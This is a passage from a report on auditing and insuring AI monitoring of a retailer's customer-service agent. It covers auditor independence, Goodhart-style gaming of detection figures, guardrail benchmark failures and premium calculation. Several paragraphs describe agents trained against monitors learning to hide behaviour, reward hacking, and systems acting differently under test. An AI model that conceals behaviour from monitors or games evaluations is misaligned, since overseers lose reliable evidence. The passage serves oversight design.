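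The retailer can use the table to work out which mistakes or lies a report could have exposed. If the vendor forgot that its monitor can't read Spanish, a level 1 auditor would probably find out by testing it in Spanish. If the vendor ran ten tests and published the best, a level 1 auditor would largely trust the published figure, but a level 2 auditor would repeat a sample of the tests and could notice that the others had gone worse. A vendor could deceive both auditors by lowering its threshold whenever they were connected and raising it again afterwards. Catching that requires continuous monitoring, or level 4 if the vendor might tamper with the monitoring too.

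Level 1 access lets the auditor turn the filters that block inputs and outputs on and off, which is especially valuable for judging a monitor. By sending the same hostile messages with the filters on and then off, the auditor can see which bad replies the filters stopped and which the agent would have refused to write anyway.

At one cent per conversation, the retailer's monitor costs about $10,000 a month to run. A level 1 audit at the prices in the table would cost the same as two and a half to five years of monitoring. An audit of one small product should be far cheaper than one of a leading AI developer, and a vendor with many customers can use a single report for all of them. The auditor can start from the records that the retailer and its payment company keep, and hardware attestation can cover part of what those records leave out.

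Vendors may refuse some kinds of access for good reasons, such as privacy law or trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company refuses without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. The retailer could write this rule into its contract. If the vendor will not let the auditor see who changed the threshold in April, the auditor should treat April's results as unsupported instead of leaving the question out of the report.

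### The company that writes the standard and sells the insurance

Even an auditor with full access may prefer not to find problems. AIUC has several roles that could create this preference. It told the Financial Stability Board that it accredits the outside auditors who assess the controls, runs the technical tests itself, and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. It also writes the standard and sells insurance to companies that pass.

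According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps the client close gaps in its policies and technical safeguards before running the tests. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, describes the same opening steps and says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. A tester who has spent weeks helping a client prepare may be reluctant to report that the preparation failed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to strictly separate checking a company's work from advising the company, which is also a long-standing rule in financial auditing.

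Zeltser reports that the security researcher Zack Korman has argued that AIUC's structure creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares this structure to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and an agency that gave too many low ratings risked losing customers to a more generous competitor. The resulting inflated ratings contributed to the crisis. AIUC's clients likewise pay for a result they hope to show to customers. The client also chooses which accredited firm examines its controls, so those firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser adds that auditors promising "fast and easy" work have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2 reports.

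AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, quotes the company's chief executive, Rune Kvist, on the value of outside testers: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." Trout and colleagues recall an earlier example, Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment and whose mark became an informal test of whether insurers would cover a product. They also point to a fall in American home fires involving electrical failure, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, after the laboratory introduced a standard for a new safety switch and electrical codes began to require it. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much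 of the fall was due to the standard.

The property insurers who founded Underwriters Laboratories paid for fire losses themselves, but AIUC apparently does not pay for its clients' losses. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets prices and accepts customers on behalf of a licensed insurer, which issues the policy and pays the claims. AIUC keeps a commission, which may include a bonus when claims are low. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, attributes this to media reports that it does not identify, and names the insurer Beazley as one partner.

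Other accounts are consistent with this description but don't confirm every detail. The newsletter Why You Should Join calls the policy "carrier-backed", meaning that a licensed insurer backs it. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the voice AI company ElevenLabs announced what it called the first policy based on AIUC-1 and said the tests had enabled "leading insurers" to offer the cover.

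If Mindgard is right, the founders' argument is weaker than it appears. Suppose a policy costs $50,000 a year, of which AIUC keeps 20%, and the insured agent causes a $1 million loss. The insurer pays the $1 million, while AIUC loses its future $10,000 a year from that client and perhaps a bonus. A run of such losses could also end the partnership and ruin the standard's reputation, so AIUC would have some reason to test well, but less than the insurer. A relying party should ask whether the licensed insurer has repeated any of AIUC's tests or merely accepted the certificate, and which company's name is on the policy.

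None of this shows that AIUC's tests are lax. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence". If one tester's methods miss a weakness, every company it certifies may have it.

Brundage and colleagues list several safeguards against conflicts of this kind. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between the auditor and the company should wait before starting work at the other. An auditing firm should not depend on one client for a large part of its income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which may be too strict for a field with so few clients. The auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but even an auditor on a fixed fee may expect a favourable report to bring more work next year. Brundage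 and colleagues therefore want companies to stop paying their auditors directly, and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Two contributors to that proposal work for AIUC.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence of how much difference such a change would make comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year field experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

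Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor. The auditors measured air and water pollution, and the state's pollution regulator could punish factories that exceeded the limits. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change these rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. The other half continued as before. For the first group:

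- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random selection of factories and measured the same pollution again, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

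Under the old rules, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some firms audited factories in both groups, and the same firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The firms therefore had the skill and equipment to measure pollution properly, and they did so once honest reports no longer lost them business.

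Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, when surveyors measured pollution independently at the end of the experiment. A standard deviation measures how much pollution varied between factories, so this was a modest change for a typical one. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate readings.

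The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. It also depended on a regulator with power to punish. An auditor who reports a low detection rate for AI monitoring will have less effect on the vendor if no customer leaves and no insurer raises its price. But the experiment does show that professional reputation is not enough to keep auditors honest when the company they examine hires and pays them.

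### Audits of platforms' safety figures

Social media companies have had their safety figures audited on a much larger scale than any AI vendor has, but they still choose and pay the auditors. In May 2022, Meta published the results of an assessment it had commissioned from the accounting firm EY, covering its content moderation figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had calculated the figures according to the specified criteria and stated them fairly in all material respects.

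That checks whether Meta's data and arithmetic were sound, but it does not establish that the criteria measure safety well. For example, Meta reports a "proactive rate", which is the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. If Meta acted on 100 posts and found 95 of them itself, the rate is 95%, and an auditor could confirm that figure as accurate even if another 900 harmful posts went unnoticed. Meta also publishes a sample-based estimate of how often users see harmful content, and an audit of that estimate would be much closer to what the retailer needs.

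The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first round of reports appeared in late 2024. Platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the auditor must check compliance with this and many other duties. This makes the law perhaps the closest existing model for auditing a monitoring claim. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with reasonable assurance.

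The Act also limits conflicts of interest. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before or after the audit. The fee may not depend on the result, and the same firm may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. However, platforms select and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on platforms, so it is unknown how much this affects the reports.

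A platform can also meet its duty to publish an accuracy figure while leaving out what a relying party most wants to know. For example, it could calculate its error rate from the removals that users appealed successfully, which would reveal some false alarms but none of the harmful posts its software missed. An auditor who accepts a company's own criteria will only check whether the company applied them correctly.

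### Hiring an auditor for the retailer's monitor

The retailer, the vendor and the insurer can copy much of the Gujarat arrangement without a new law. Before March, they could agree on four firms, excluding any that has advised the vendor or earns a large share of its income from the vendor, and draw one by lot. The vendor would pay a fixed fee into an account that the insurer or a bank controls, and the auditor would receive the fee whatever the result. The three should draw the firm before the period begins, because once a large claim arrives, the insurer might prefer an auditor who finds that the monitor was off.

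Repeat checks need more thought, because improper promises are much rarer than polluting factories. Suppose the auditor's reviewers read 47,000 unflagged conversations, find three improper promises and hide them to please the vendor. A second firm that rereads a random 5% of the conversations has only a 14% chance of coming across any of the three, and rereading everything would double the cost.

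The retailer can instead test the reviewers with seeded cases. It uses earlier complaints to find 20 real conversations in which the monitor missed an improper promise, and mixes them into the pile without telling the auditor or the vendor which they are. Reviewers who recognise 90% of improper promises should report about 18 of the 20, but if they quietly mark half of what they find as harmless, they would report only about nine. The retailer would see that shortfall before relying on the report.

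## Detecting monitoring that is tuned to its own metrics

A vendor can raise a figure without improving its monitor, and an honest auditor can still confirm that figure. Once a contract sets a target of 95%, the vendor looks for the easiest way to reach it, which may leave customers no safer.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." Goodhart's law is better known in a shorter form, which says that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target.

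### Four ways a measure goes wrong

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism requires someone whose aims differ from those of the person relying on the measure.

Regressional Goodhart comes from errors in the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, which would also select some tall people who can't play. Suppose the retailer tests 20 monitors, each on its own 200 seeded cases, and buys the one with the highest score. If all 20 really catch 86%, luck alone will lift the best score to about 91%. The retailer may then think its monitor has deteriorated when the next test shows 86%.

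Extremal Goodhart happens when someone pushes a measure beyond the range in which it worked. A monitor that blocks more replies prevents more harm, up to a point. But if it blocks every third reply, customers stop using the chat, and nobody knows what advice they get instead.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure without changing the conditions that used to produce it. Companies that close alerts within an hour may have fewer losses because they employ enough people to read the alerts. If the retailer orders the same few staff to close alerts within an hour, the staff will read each one less carefully, so losses probably won't fall even though closing times improve.

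In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits the measure for their own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A vendor that supplies both the agent and the monitor, and charges for each blocked reply, has a similar incentive to supply a sloppier agent, because the monitor would then have more replies to block.

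### From 86% to 97% without catching anything more

In April the retailer's monitor caught 1,200 of 1,400 improper promises. It did worst on the 300 that came with bad financial advice, catching only 130. Suppose the vendor now argues that financial advice is a separate subject and drops those 300 from the definition of harm. The monitor caught 1,070 of the other 1,100, so its detection rate rises from 86% to 97%, even though the vendor has changed no code and customers receive the same replies.

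It can get worse. Under the new definition, the 130 flags on financial advice count as false alarms, so the vendor has a reason to retrain the monitor to stop raising them. With an ordinary improper promise costing 1 and a promise with bad advice costing 25, as before, the results are:

| | Original definition | Advice left out | Advice left out and monitor retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported detection rate | 86% | 97% | 97% |
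| Improper promises missed, with or without advice | 200 | 200 | 330 |
| Share of the total cost caught | 50% | 50% | 12% |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that which form applies depends on how extreme the gaps between the measure and the true goal can be. A simple count of promises is therefore riskiest as a target when a few promises are far harder to keep than the rest.

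A relying party can spot a narrowed definition because the same report shows fewer harmful events and a higher detection rate. Here, 300 improper promises are no longer counted. The retailer should ask for one month's results under both definitions, which takes little extra work because the reviewers have already judged the conversations. A new definition may be legitimate, for example if a specialised monitor now handles financial questions, but then the vendor should be able to produce that monitor's figures.

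### Other ways to raise a figure

A vendor can also choose a threshold that suits the test. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, report an example from their own Polish safety classifier. Their main test set had 520 prompts, 505 of them about crime, and almost no safe text. When they picked the thresholds that scored best on this kind of data, the crime threshold fell to 0.025 and the classifier flagged every safe text as criminal. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.93. Labelling every prompt "crime" would have scored 0.91. With thresholds fitted to a mixture that included safe text, the classifier flagged only 5.5% of safe text, but its average F1 across five categories of harm on the original test fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

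The same researchers nearly drew a false conclusion when comparing their classifier with a competitor. Theirs scored 0.70 and the competitor scored 0.62, but they had tuned only their own. After they tuned both, the competitor led 0.78 to 0.71, though the test was too small to determine which was better. A buyer comparing two vendors should therefore ask who set each threshold and on what data.

A dishonest vendor could lower its threshold when the test starts on 1 March and raise it again when the test ends on 1 June. Flags per thousand conversations would jump on the first date and drop on the second, while the monitor's scores stayed much the same. The retailer's contract fixes the threshold at 0.7, so the vendor might shift the scores instead. The auditor can detect that by rerunning a fixed set of old conversations before, during and after the test and comparing the scores.

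Some vendors advertise the number of alerts instead of a rate. A count such as "We blocked 50,000 threats last month" can rise because the monitor detects more, but also because the agent behaves worse or the monitor raises more false alarms. A missing denominator should make a buyer suspicious. *TRACE* (2026) warns that the share of flags that are correct is no substitute for the detection rate.

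Heavy blocking can raise the detection rate while driving people to tools that nobody monitors. Suppose customers get so many stock answers that a fifth of the customers ask the retailer's shop staff instead, and the staff paste the questions into a chatbot on their own phones. If that chatbot makes improper promises as often as the agent did, 280 improper promises a month reach customers unchecked. If the stricter monitor catches 97% of the remaining 1,120, it misses 34. The total reaching customers rises from 200 to 314, though the vendor can report that the detection rate improved from 86% to 97%. The warning sign is a fall in monitored conversations without a similar fall in customers' questions overall.

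Averages can also hide poor detection of rare or severe harms. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested marketed monitoring tools on harmful questions in eleven categories. NVIDIA's NeMo caught an average of 86% across the categories, but only 27% in the expert advice category. Leaving out that category would have raised the average to 92%. A relying party should be wary of a vendor that reports only an overall score, or that tested its most serious category on only a handful of cases.

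Results that cluster just above a pass mark are suspicious too, as they were in the Gujarat pollution readings. Suppose the auditor runs 200 new seeded cases a month and the pass mark is 190. Even if the monitor never changes, its score should typically vary by about three cases from month to month. The chance that six scores in a row fall between 190 and 192 is less than one in 250, whatever the monitor's true detection rate. Such a streak might mean that somebody repeats each failed test until the monitor passes. The insurer should ask for the results of every test run, including any that the vendor or auditor discarded.

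### Public tests and unseen prompts

The best evidence that monitors' published scores can mislead comes from studies that compare familiar prompts with unfamiliar ones.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, using 105,000 samples from 18 datasets. Fomin tested the probes in the usual way, on prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, and also by leaving out one whole dataset at a time during training and testing on that dataset. The scores are AUCs, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

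*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) ran ten freely available monitors on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on live traffic from customers of Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, including three categories of harm that Sangfor's own monitor had been letting through. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) used prompts that red-teamers had written to attack financial question-answering systems.

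| Study | Monitor | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | AUC |
| The same | Probe on Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | AUC |
| Young | Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | Accuracy |
| The same | WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | Accuracy |
| The same | Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | Accuracy |
| Ming and colleagues | Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.68 to 0.96 on six public tests | 0.21, 0.55 and 0.63 on three new harms | F1 |
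| *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* | Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.34 | F1 |
| The same | ShieldGemma | 0.83 | 0.55 | F1 |

In Young's study, a buyer could have learned almost nothing from a monitor's public score about how it handled the new prompts. Across the nine monitors for which Young gives both scores, the rank correlation is about 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The sample is small, though, and each new-prompt score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

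A monitor can also improve greatly with little change in its public test scores. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work for Sangfor, retrained the company's monitor on the new harms. Its F1 scores in those three categories rose from 0.22–0.61 to at least 0.98, while its scores on the six public tests moved by at most about 0.03. An equally large decline might be just as hard to detect from the public scores.

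### Why the scores fall

One possible cause is contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. Górski and colleagues checked a public Polish test that seemed ideal for their classifier, found 899 of its 900 items in their training data, and left it out of their results. Young suggests that contamination may have caused Qwen3Guard-8B's large drop but cannot prove it. The monitor may instead have adapted too closely to the style of public prompts, or may be less capable with unfamiliar ones.

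A monitor may also have learned to recognise the source of a prompt instead of the harm in it. Six of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe could classify many prompts correctly just by telling office emails from typical attack prompts. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But switching off 14 features that looked like such shortcuts hardly changed the score, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the drop. None of seven standard remedies eliminated the drop. The test by Mariaccia and colleagues suggests a similar weakness in marketed tools. LLM Guard detected many known jailbreak formats, but no more than 3.3% of plainly worded harmful questions in any category.

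New prompts may be harder than the public ones, and this explains part of the drop in accuracy Young found. Young disguised many of the new prompts as business or research requests, such as a supposed supplier asking how to get into a vendor database. Also, 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, whereas the public collections included hundreds of harmless prompts, which a lenient monitor classifies correctly by letting them through.

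Finally, the test may use a definition of harm that the monitor never learned. One of Sangfor's new categories was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which many developers would not have thought to include. *GuardNet* (2026) reports the largest fall, in which a monitor called protectai-v2 went from a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation, but the choice of test may explain more of it. The developer built the monitor to detect attempts to hijack an AI system's instructions, and the unseen prompts were mostly either harmless or direct requests for harmful content. Fomin also found that the monitor caught none of the harmful requests in his data.

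Mismatched definitions are probably the biggest danger for the retailer. The monitors in the financial study, in their default settings, caught between 0% and 32% of questions that sought financial advice or help with transactions. Most missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a popular investment fund. They did even worse on the systems' answers, where the best monitor caught 12% of all violations. When the researchers added financial categories to ShieldGemma's instructions, it caught 73% of the questions seeking advice or help with transactions, but it also flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business queries. A general-purpose monitor with a high public score may therefore miss nearly all the replies that cost this retailer most, and rewriting its instructions may not be enough to fix that.

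Buyers can ask a vendor how it checked for contamination. One simple method, described in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), is to look for long runs of identical text in the training and test data. The paper reports no shared runs of ten or more words or word fragments. This rules out verbatim copying of that length but not paraphrases.

A good score on a fresh test also doesn't prove that a vendor's older scores were honest. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of language models, some of which were deliberately trained on test questions. Those versions still did at least as well as the others on tasks that had leaked less. The buyer should give the fresh score more weight because the fresh test is closer to what the monitor will face.

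### When monitor scores train the agent

Training an AI model against its monitor can teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it, although *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can reverse this. So if the monitor raises fewer flags, the retailer's agent may be making fewer improper promises, or it may be wording them in ways the monitor misses.

A relying party should ask whether anyone used the monitor's scores, or examples chosen by the monitor, to train or adjust the agent. If so, the vendor's flag counts are no longer independent evidence about the agent's behaviour. The reviewers' random sample becomes more important, because their judgments played no part in the training. The vendor could also keep a second monitor that it never uses in training, and report results from both.

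### Defences and what they cost

Brundage and colleagues want audits to include protection against gaming. The obvious protection is a secret test that changes each time. If writing one realistic case takes ten minutes, writing 200 new cases takes about 33 hours, far less than the 1,600 hours needed to read 47,000 conversations. Language models can help write them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates new exam-style questions. Three leading models showed much less sign of having memorised these questions than those from existing tests.

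A test case stops being secret once the vendor's monitor has read it, because the text is then in the vendor's log, so the auditor should use each case once or run the test inside an enclave. A vendor also can't dispute a wrongly labelled case it has never seen. The auditor can solve both problems by handing over the cases after each test and writing new ones for the next.

Scores are harder to compare when the test changes. If the retailer's monitor scores 95% in spring and 88% in summer, the monitor may have got worse, or the summer test may have been harder. The auditor can run a second, freely available monitor, unchanged, on both tests. If that monitor's score also falls by about seven points, a harder test is the more likely explanation.

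Unannounced tests catch vendors that behave well only when they expect a test. Suppose the monitor catches 190 of 200 seeded cases in an announced test and 172 of 200 comparable cases in an unannounced test at a random time. If the announcement made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about once in 500 such comparisons. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyses tests as a game between an evaluator and an AI system that may be misaligned, and concludes that in a well-designed test the system cannot tell testing from real use. The vendor should not be able to tell either, so the test cases should come from ordinary customer accounts, at ordinary hours and a few at a time. The drawback is that the auditor needs permanent access to the live system.

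Relying parties can also combine measures that are hard to improve together. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate but also the number of false alarms. Narrowing the definition of harm doesn't reduce customers' complaints. The retailer could track the detection rate, false alarms, the share of cost caught, complaints and the number of customers who abandon the chat. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) supports this approach for AI agents, which shift effort from what the evaluator ignores to what the evaluator measures. But it also conjectures that a sufficiently capable agent could increase the difficulty of assessing its work faster than the evaluator can improve the assessment.

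Each extra measure costs money and gives an honest vendor another chance to fail. If a good monitor has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent measures by bad luck, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The contract should therefore specify in advance which failures matter and when a failure leads to a second test instead of a penalty.

Audits of outcomes are the hardest to game, because the vendor does not control the payment company's refund records, the retailer's complaints or the courts' files. They are also slow, and the retailer would need more than nine months to detect a halving of formal complaints about financial advice. The retailer could also distort the complaint count by making its complaint form harder to find.

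For a company of this size, unannounced seeded cases, with results broken down by type of harm, are probably the best value. The retailer can add the other measures cheaply where it already keeps the records they need.

### Why an imperfect measure still beats none

Monitoring figures are still useful, because a vendor that tunes its monitor to them has to change a definition, move a threshold or discard a test, and an auditor can find those changes. A vendor that reports no figures can neglect its monitor without making any of them. The drop from 1,400 to 1,100 harmful replies, for example, looks suspicious only because somebody had counted them in April.

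An imperfect measure also usually contains some information. In the simplest model that Manheim and Garrabrant discuss, the measure equals the true goal plus random error. Monitors with high scores are then worse than their scores suggest, but still better on average than monitors picked at random. Young's results are a reason not to rely on that advantage when the test prompts differ from those the monitor will face. The retailer should put most weight on a measurement made on its own traffic, even a rough one.

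A bonus for every additional percentage point also encourages more gaming than a minimum standard does, because Goodhart effects grow with the effort people put into raising a measure. The retailer could reject any monitor that clearly catches less than, say, 80% of improper promises, and then choose among the rest by how they handle financial advice.

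## Pricing insurance without a loss history

Once the retailer's insurer has an auditor's figures, it must decide how much to discount the premium for the monitor. Insurers usually set such a discount by comparing past claims from customers with and without the safeguard, but they have almost no past claims involving AI agents.

### How insurers normally build a premium

An insurer starts with the expected annual loss, which is the number of claims it expects in a year multiplied by the average cost of a claim. Suppose companies like the retailer that have no monitor make an average of 0.4 claims a year (two every five years), and the average claim costs $150,000. The expected loss is then $60,000 a year.

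The premium also has to cover the insurer's expenses and profit. According to Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations*, the profit may include the return that investors expect for the capital they put at risk. Sales commissions and profit are usually percentages of the premium, so the insurer divides by what is left after them. A training presentation from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2018) gives the standard formula:

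premium = (expected loss + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − variable expenses − target profit)

Here variable expenses and profit are shares of the premium. In this simplified example, all the insurer's expenses are variable and make up 25% of the premium, and profit makes up another 10%. Without a monitor, the retailer would pay $60,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $92,300 a year.

*Basic Ratemaking*, Werner and Modlin's textbook for trainee actuaries, centers on an equation that balances an insurer's expected future income and costs. Past claims matter only as a guide to future ones. They are a good guide for cars, because cars change slowly and crashes are common, but a poor one for an AI agent whose model the vendor may replace twice before the policy comes up for renewal.

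### Which conditions of insurability AI strains

In 1982 Baruch Berliner listed eight criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense them to six. An agent like the retailer's strains all of them to some degree:

| Condition | The difficulty with AI agents |
|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Small errors are a certainty at this volume; only the serious disputes are a matter of chance |
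| The insurer can estimate how likely and how costly losses are | There are few past claims, and the systems keep changing |
| Losses are independent of each other | Many companies rely on the same few models |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | The worst incidents are becoming more expensive |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Uncertainty raises the price, perhaps beyond what customers will pay |
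| Cover does not encourage carelessness or deliberate harm | An insured company may stop reading its monitor's alerts |

The second and fourth conditions are moving in different directions. Trout and colleagues estimate that from 2023 to 2025, recorded incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period, although the data are too noisy for firm conclusions. Over the same years, the largest disputes grew from one over a discount a chatbot invented to a solar company's lawsuit against Google over false AI search results, which allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. An insurer that looked only at the falling rate could set aside far too little money for rare, large claims.

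Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements rather than the wording of signed policies. They discuss three cases at the edge of what private insurance can handle. The first is an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out, a combination that makes data theft easy. The retailer's agent has all three properties, and Leung and colleagues would want controls in place before anyone insures such a system. The second is a company that deliberately exaggerates what its AI can do. Insurers have long refused to cover intentional acts, so a vendor that knew its 95% figure was false might have no cover. The third is many companies' dependence on a few AI models, the only one of the three that they consider a new problem for insurance.

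### How little a clean record reveals

A vendor may point out that none of its customers has made a claim. An insurer can weigh this record by starting with an estimate of the claim rate and updating it each year.

One common way to do this describes the insurer's initial uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a curve over all the possible yearly claim rates. The curve has two settings, called shape and rate, and its average is the shape divided by the rate. With a shape of 2 and a rate of 5, the average is 0.4 claims a year. This gives the initial estimate as much weight as if the insurer had already watched the retailer for five years and seen two claims. If *k* claims then arrive in *n* years, the new estimate is:

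expected claims per year = (2 + *k*) ÷ (5 + *n*)

| Record | Calculation | Expected claims per year |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 ÷ 5 | 0.40 |
| One year without claims | 2 ÷ 6 | 0.33 |
| Three years without claims | 2 ÷ 8 | 0.25 |
| One year with one claim | 3 ÷ 6 | 0.50 |

A clean year lowers the estimate by a sixth. To lower it by 95%, the retailer would need 95 clean years.

Years without a claim are weak evidence that a monitor works, because they are common anyway. Under the insurer's initial estimate, a company has a 69% chance of going one year without a claim and a 39% chance of going three. A monitor that halved the claim rate would raise the three-year figure to 59%, so three years without a claim are only about one and a half times as likely with such a monitor as without it.

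The result also depends on how confident the insurer was in its initial estimate. A shape of 20 and a rate of 50 give the same initial average of 0.4, but three clean years would lower it only to 0.38. The insurer cannot calculate which starting point is right from so little experience.

Pooling many customers helps. Under the earlier formula for comparing two groups, an insurer would need about 120 retailers with a monitor and 120 without to have an 80% chance of detecting, within a year, that monitors halve the claim rate. The retailers would have to be very similar, and the monitors would have to be assigned at random. Few insurers have 240 such customers today. Trout and colleagues add that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so even a good data set describes systems that companies have since replaced.

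### Using test results in place of past claims

Trout and colleagues therefore propose a formula that relies partly on tests:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

| Term | What the insurer would use | For the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Past incidents, similar claims that did not involve AI, and red teaming | What lawsuits over bad advice from human staff have cost |
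| Probability | Tests of how often the system fails in expected conditions | Bad advice per million conversations |
| Exposure | Amount of AI use, instead of company revenue | 12 million conversations a year |
| System | The design and its safeguards | A discount for the monitor |
| Sector | How serious mistakes are in that line of business | Retail, but with some consumer credit |
| Accumulation | A surcharge for losses that strike many customers at once | Depends on who supplies the model |

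Tests replace past claims mainly in the first two terms. Red teaming suggests the worst that could happen. If skilled testers spend a week on the retailer's agent and can't get it to refund more than $500, the insurer has some reason to expect smaller losses from refund fraud. Tests in ordinary conditions show how often the agent fails. Both kinds of test measure the system as it is now, and they can distinguish two agents that share a model but have different safeguards, which an industry-wide average of past claims cannot.

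However, an insurer can use tests to estimate how often the agent gives bad advice, but not how often bad advice leads to a claim. Without a monitor, the retailer receives 10 formal complaints about financial advice per million conversations, or 120 a year. If one complaint in 300 becomes an insured claim, the retailer makes 0.4 claims a year. The insurer has to get the one-in-300 figure from another source, perhaps complaints about human advisers. If the true figure is one in 100, the expected loss is $180,000 instead of $60,000, and testing the agent would not reveal the error.

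The exposure term should be easier to get right. One retailer may use its agents for a few internal summaries, while another with the same revenue uses them to answer every customer's question. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could report a customer's usage to its insurer, much as a tracking device reports a driver's mileage.

The insurer must also avoid counting the monitor twice. If testers ran the agent with its monitor on, the probability already reflects what the monitor catches. A discount under "system" for having a monitor would halve the expected loss a second time, from $30,000 to $15,000.

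Trout and colleagues call the formula schematic, and it leaves out two things an insurer has to charge for. The first is expenses, because the formula's denominator accounts only for profit. With an expected loss of $30,000 and a 10% profit margin, the formula gives a premium of about $33,300. If expenses were 25% of that premium, or about $8,300, the insurer would lose about $5,000 a year on average.

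The other is a charge for uncertainty. Xu and colleagues include one in their own formula:

premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected loss + *λ* × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

The insurer chooses *θ* to cover costs and profit, and *λ* to reflect the cost of keeping money ready for bad outcomes. The larger *λ* is, the further the fair discount for a monitor that halves the number of claims falls below 50%. If claims arrive independently and cost $150,000 each, such a monitor cuts the expected loss by 50%, but it cuts the average cost of the worst 5% of years by only 37%, from about $326,000 to $206,000, because a bad year still contains at least one claim.

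### What it costs to believe the wrong figure

Leaving that charge aside for now, the premium depends almost entirely on what the insurer believes about the monitor:

| Share of the loss the monitor prevents | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $92,300 |
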